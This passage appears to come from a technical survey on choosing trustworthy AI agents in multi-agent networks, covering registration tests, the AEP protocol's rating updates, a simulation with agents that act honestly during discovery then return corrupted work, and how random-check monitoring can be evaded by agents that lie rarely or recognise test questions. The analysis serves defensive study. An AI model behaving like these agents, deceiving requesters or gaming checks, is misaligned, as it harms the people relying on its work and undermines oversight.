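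An operator who controls the prompts can retest an agent whenever its prompt changes. This takes fairly little compute, since calculating the new weights requires only that agent's new results and one matrix multiplication. If another organisation runs the agent, however, its prompt can change without the operator knowing.

The router could also add results from ordinary work to the same formula, but a large benchmark would make the score slow to change. Suppose an agent answered 80% of 500 security questions correctly at registration, and its nearest rival answered 70% correctly. In the simplified version of the formula, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. If the first agent then got every new question wrong, the router would still choose it over the rival until the 72nd wrong answer. Counting recent results more heavily would shorten the delay.

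### AEP's record of work after entry

*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses results from ordinary work to choose agents. Its Agent Exchange Protocol lets agents with different owners find each other, request help and keep signed records of what happened.

AEP still begins with descriptions. An agent that needs help compares its request with the other agents' public descriptions of their skills and memory. It drops any agent that is blacklisted, unreachable or below a minimum trust score. It then multiplies each remaining agent's match score by $0.7+0.3q$, where $q$ is a quality rating from 0 to 1. After receiving the work, it scores the work's usefulness $\Psi$, also from 0 to 1, and updates the rating:

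$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)q+\eta\Psi$$

$\eta$ sets how quickly old results lose their influence. If $\eta$ is 0.2, four useless answers in a row lower a rating of 0.8 to 0.33, however many good answers came before them. Credibility scores are similar, but they set how much an agent's answer counts, while AEP's ratings also affect whether anyone asks the agent.

A good description can still outweigh a bad record, because the quality rating can lower a match score by at most 30%. An agent with a rating of zero would rank above one with a rating of 0.8 if its description matched the request 35% better. It would be excluded only if its trust score fell or it was blacklisted.

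#### Agents that turn malicious once hired

Wang and colleagues tested AEP on programming tasks in a medium-sized simulated network. The malicious agents behaved like ordinary collaborators during discovery, when other agents were looking for help, then returned plausible but corrupted work. A check based only on their behaviour during discovery would have admitted them.

The comparison systems were an A2A set-up, in which agents ask contacts they already know, and a broadcast system, in which they ask every agent they can reach. Wang and colleagues also gave both systems a filter that screens messages for unsafe content. Loss is the drop in each system's score with malicious agents present, as a share of its score without them. Contact is the share of contacts that were malicious, early and late in the run.

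| System | Loss at 10% malicious | Loss at 40% malicious | Contact at 10% | Contact at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | 0% | 3.5% | 16.7% → 0% | 50.0% → 0% |
| A2A | 1.7% | 100% | 33.3% → 33.3% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| A2A with filter | 35.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% → 33.3% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Broadcast | 0% | 35.0% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Broadcast with filter | 0% | 30.0% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 40.0% → 40.0% |

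AEP's advantage is clear only when 40% of the agents are malicious. At 10%, the broadcast system also lost nothing, even though it kept contacting malicious agents.

At 40%, the filter halved A2A's loss but barely helped the broadcast system, and it never changed which agents either system contacted. Corrupted code often doesn't look unsafe, so a filter for unsafe content can miss it. AEP could respond to the quality of the work and stop contacting agents whose work was poor.

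These percentages may be based on small numbers. For example, one malicious contact in six would give a rate of 16.7%. If the later period also had six contacts and nothing had changed, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no malicious ones. At a true rate of 50%, that chance would be under 2%, so the fall at 40% is much better evidence that AEP learned to avoid malicious agents. The A2A results also look noisy, since adding the filter increased the loss at 10% from 1.7% to 35.7%.

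AEP was no better than chance at first. Half of its early contacts were malicious, compared with 40% of all agents. Its later choices improved because earlier requesters had received bad work and recorded it. These records can also spread to agents that have never dealt with the culprit, but a signed record proves only who gave a rating, not whether the rating was fair. The malicious agents in this test corrupted their work. A test in which they also gave honest agents bad ratings would show how much AEP depends on truthful feedback.

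### What monitoring adds to a test at entry

A test at registration and monitoring in use catch different liars.

| Situation | Test at registration | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lies about everything from the start | Excludes it before it gets any work | Excludes it after some bad work |
| Agent lies on a topic that the test covers | Lowers its score on that topic | Catches it if someone can judge the answers |
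| Agent lies on a topic that the test leaves out | Misses it | Catches it if someone can judge the answers |
| Someone replaces an honest agent's role later | Misses it until the next test | Can notice that its work has become worse |

How quickly monitoring catches a lying agent depends on how often it lies. Suppose an operator checks a random 10% of an agent's answers and suspends the agent after four checked answers in a row are wrong. Suppose also that the agent is right 80% of the time when it is honest, and that its answers are independent.

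| Agent's behaviour | Average number of tasks before suspension |
|---|---|
| Honest | 7,800 |
| Lies on one question in 20 | 3,950 |
| Lies on half of the questions | 170 |
| Lies on every question | 40 |

The rule catches a complete change of role fairly quickly, after about 40 bad answers. It is almost useless against the agent that lies on one question in 20. It would suspend that agent after thousands of tasks, only about twice as fast as it would suspend an honest agent. Keeping a separate record for each topic would help if the lies were concentrated on one topic.

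The operator could also mix benchmark questions into the agent's ordinary work. The answers would be easy to mark, and the questions would test the agent with its current system prompt instead of the one it had at registration. They would have to resemble real tasks closely, because an agent that recognised them could answer them honestly and lie on the rest.
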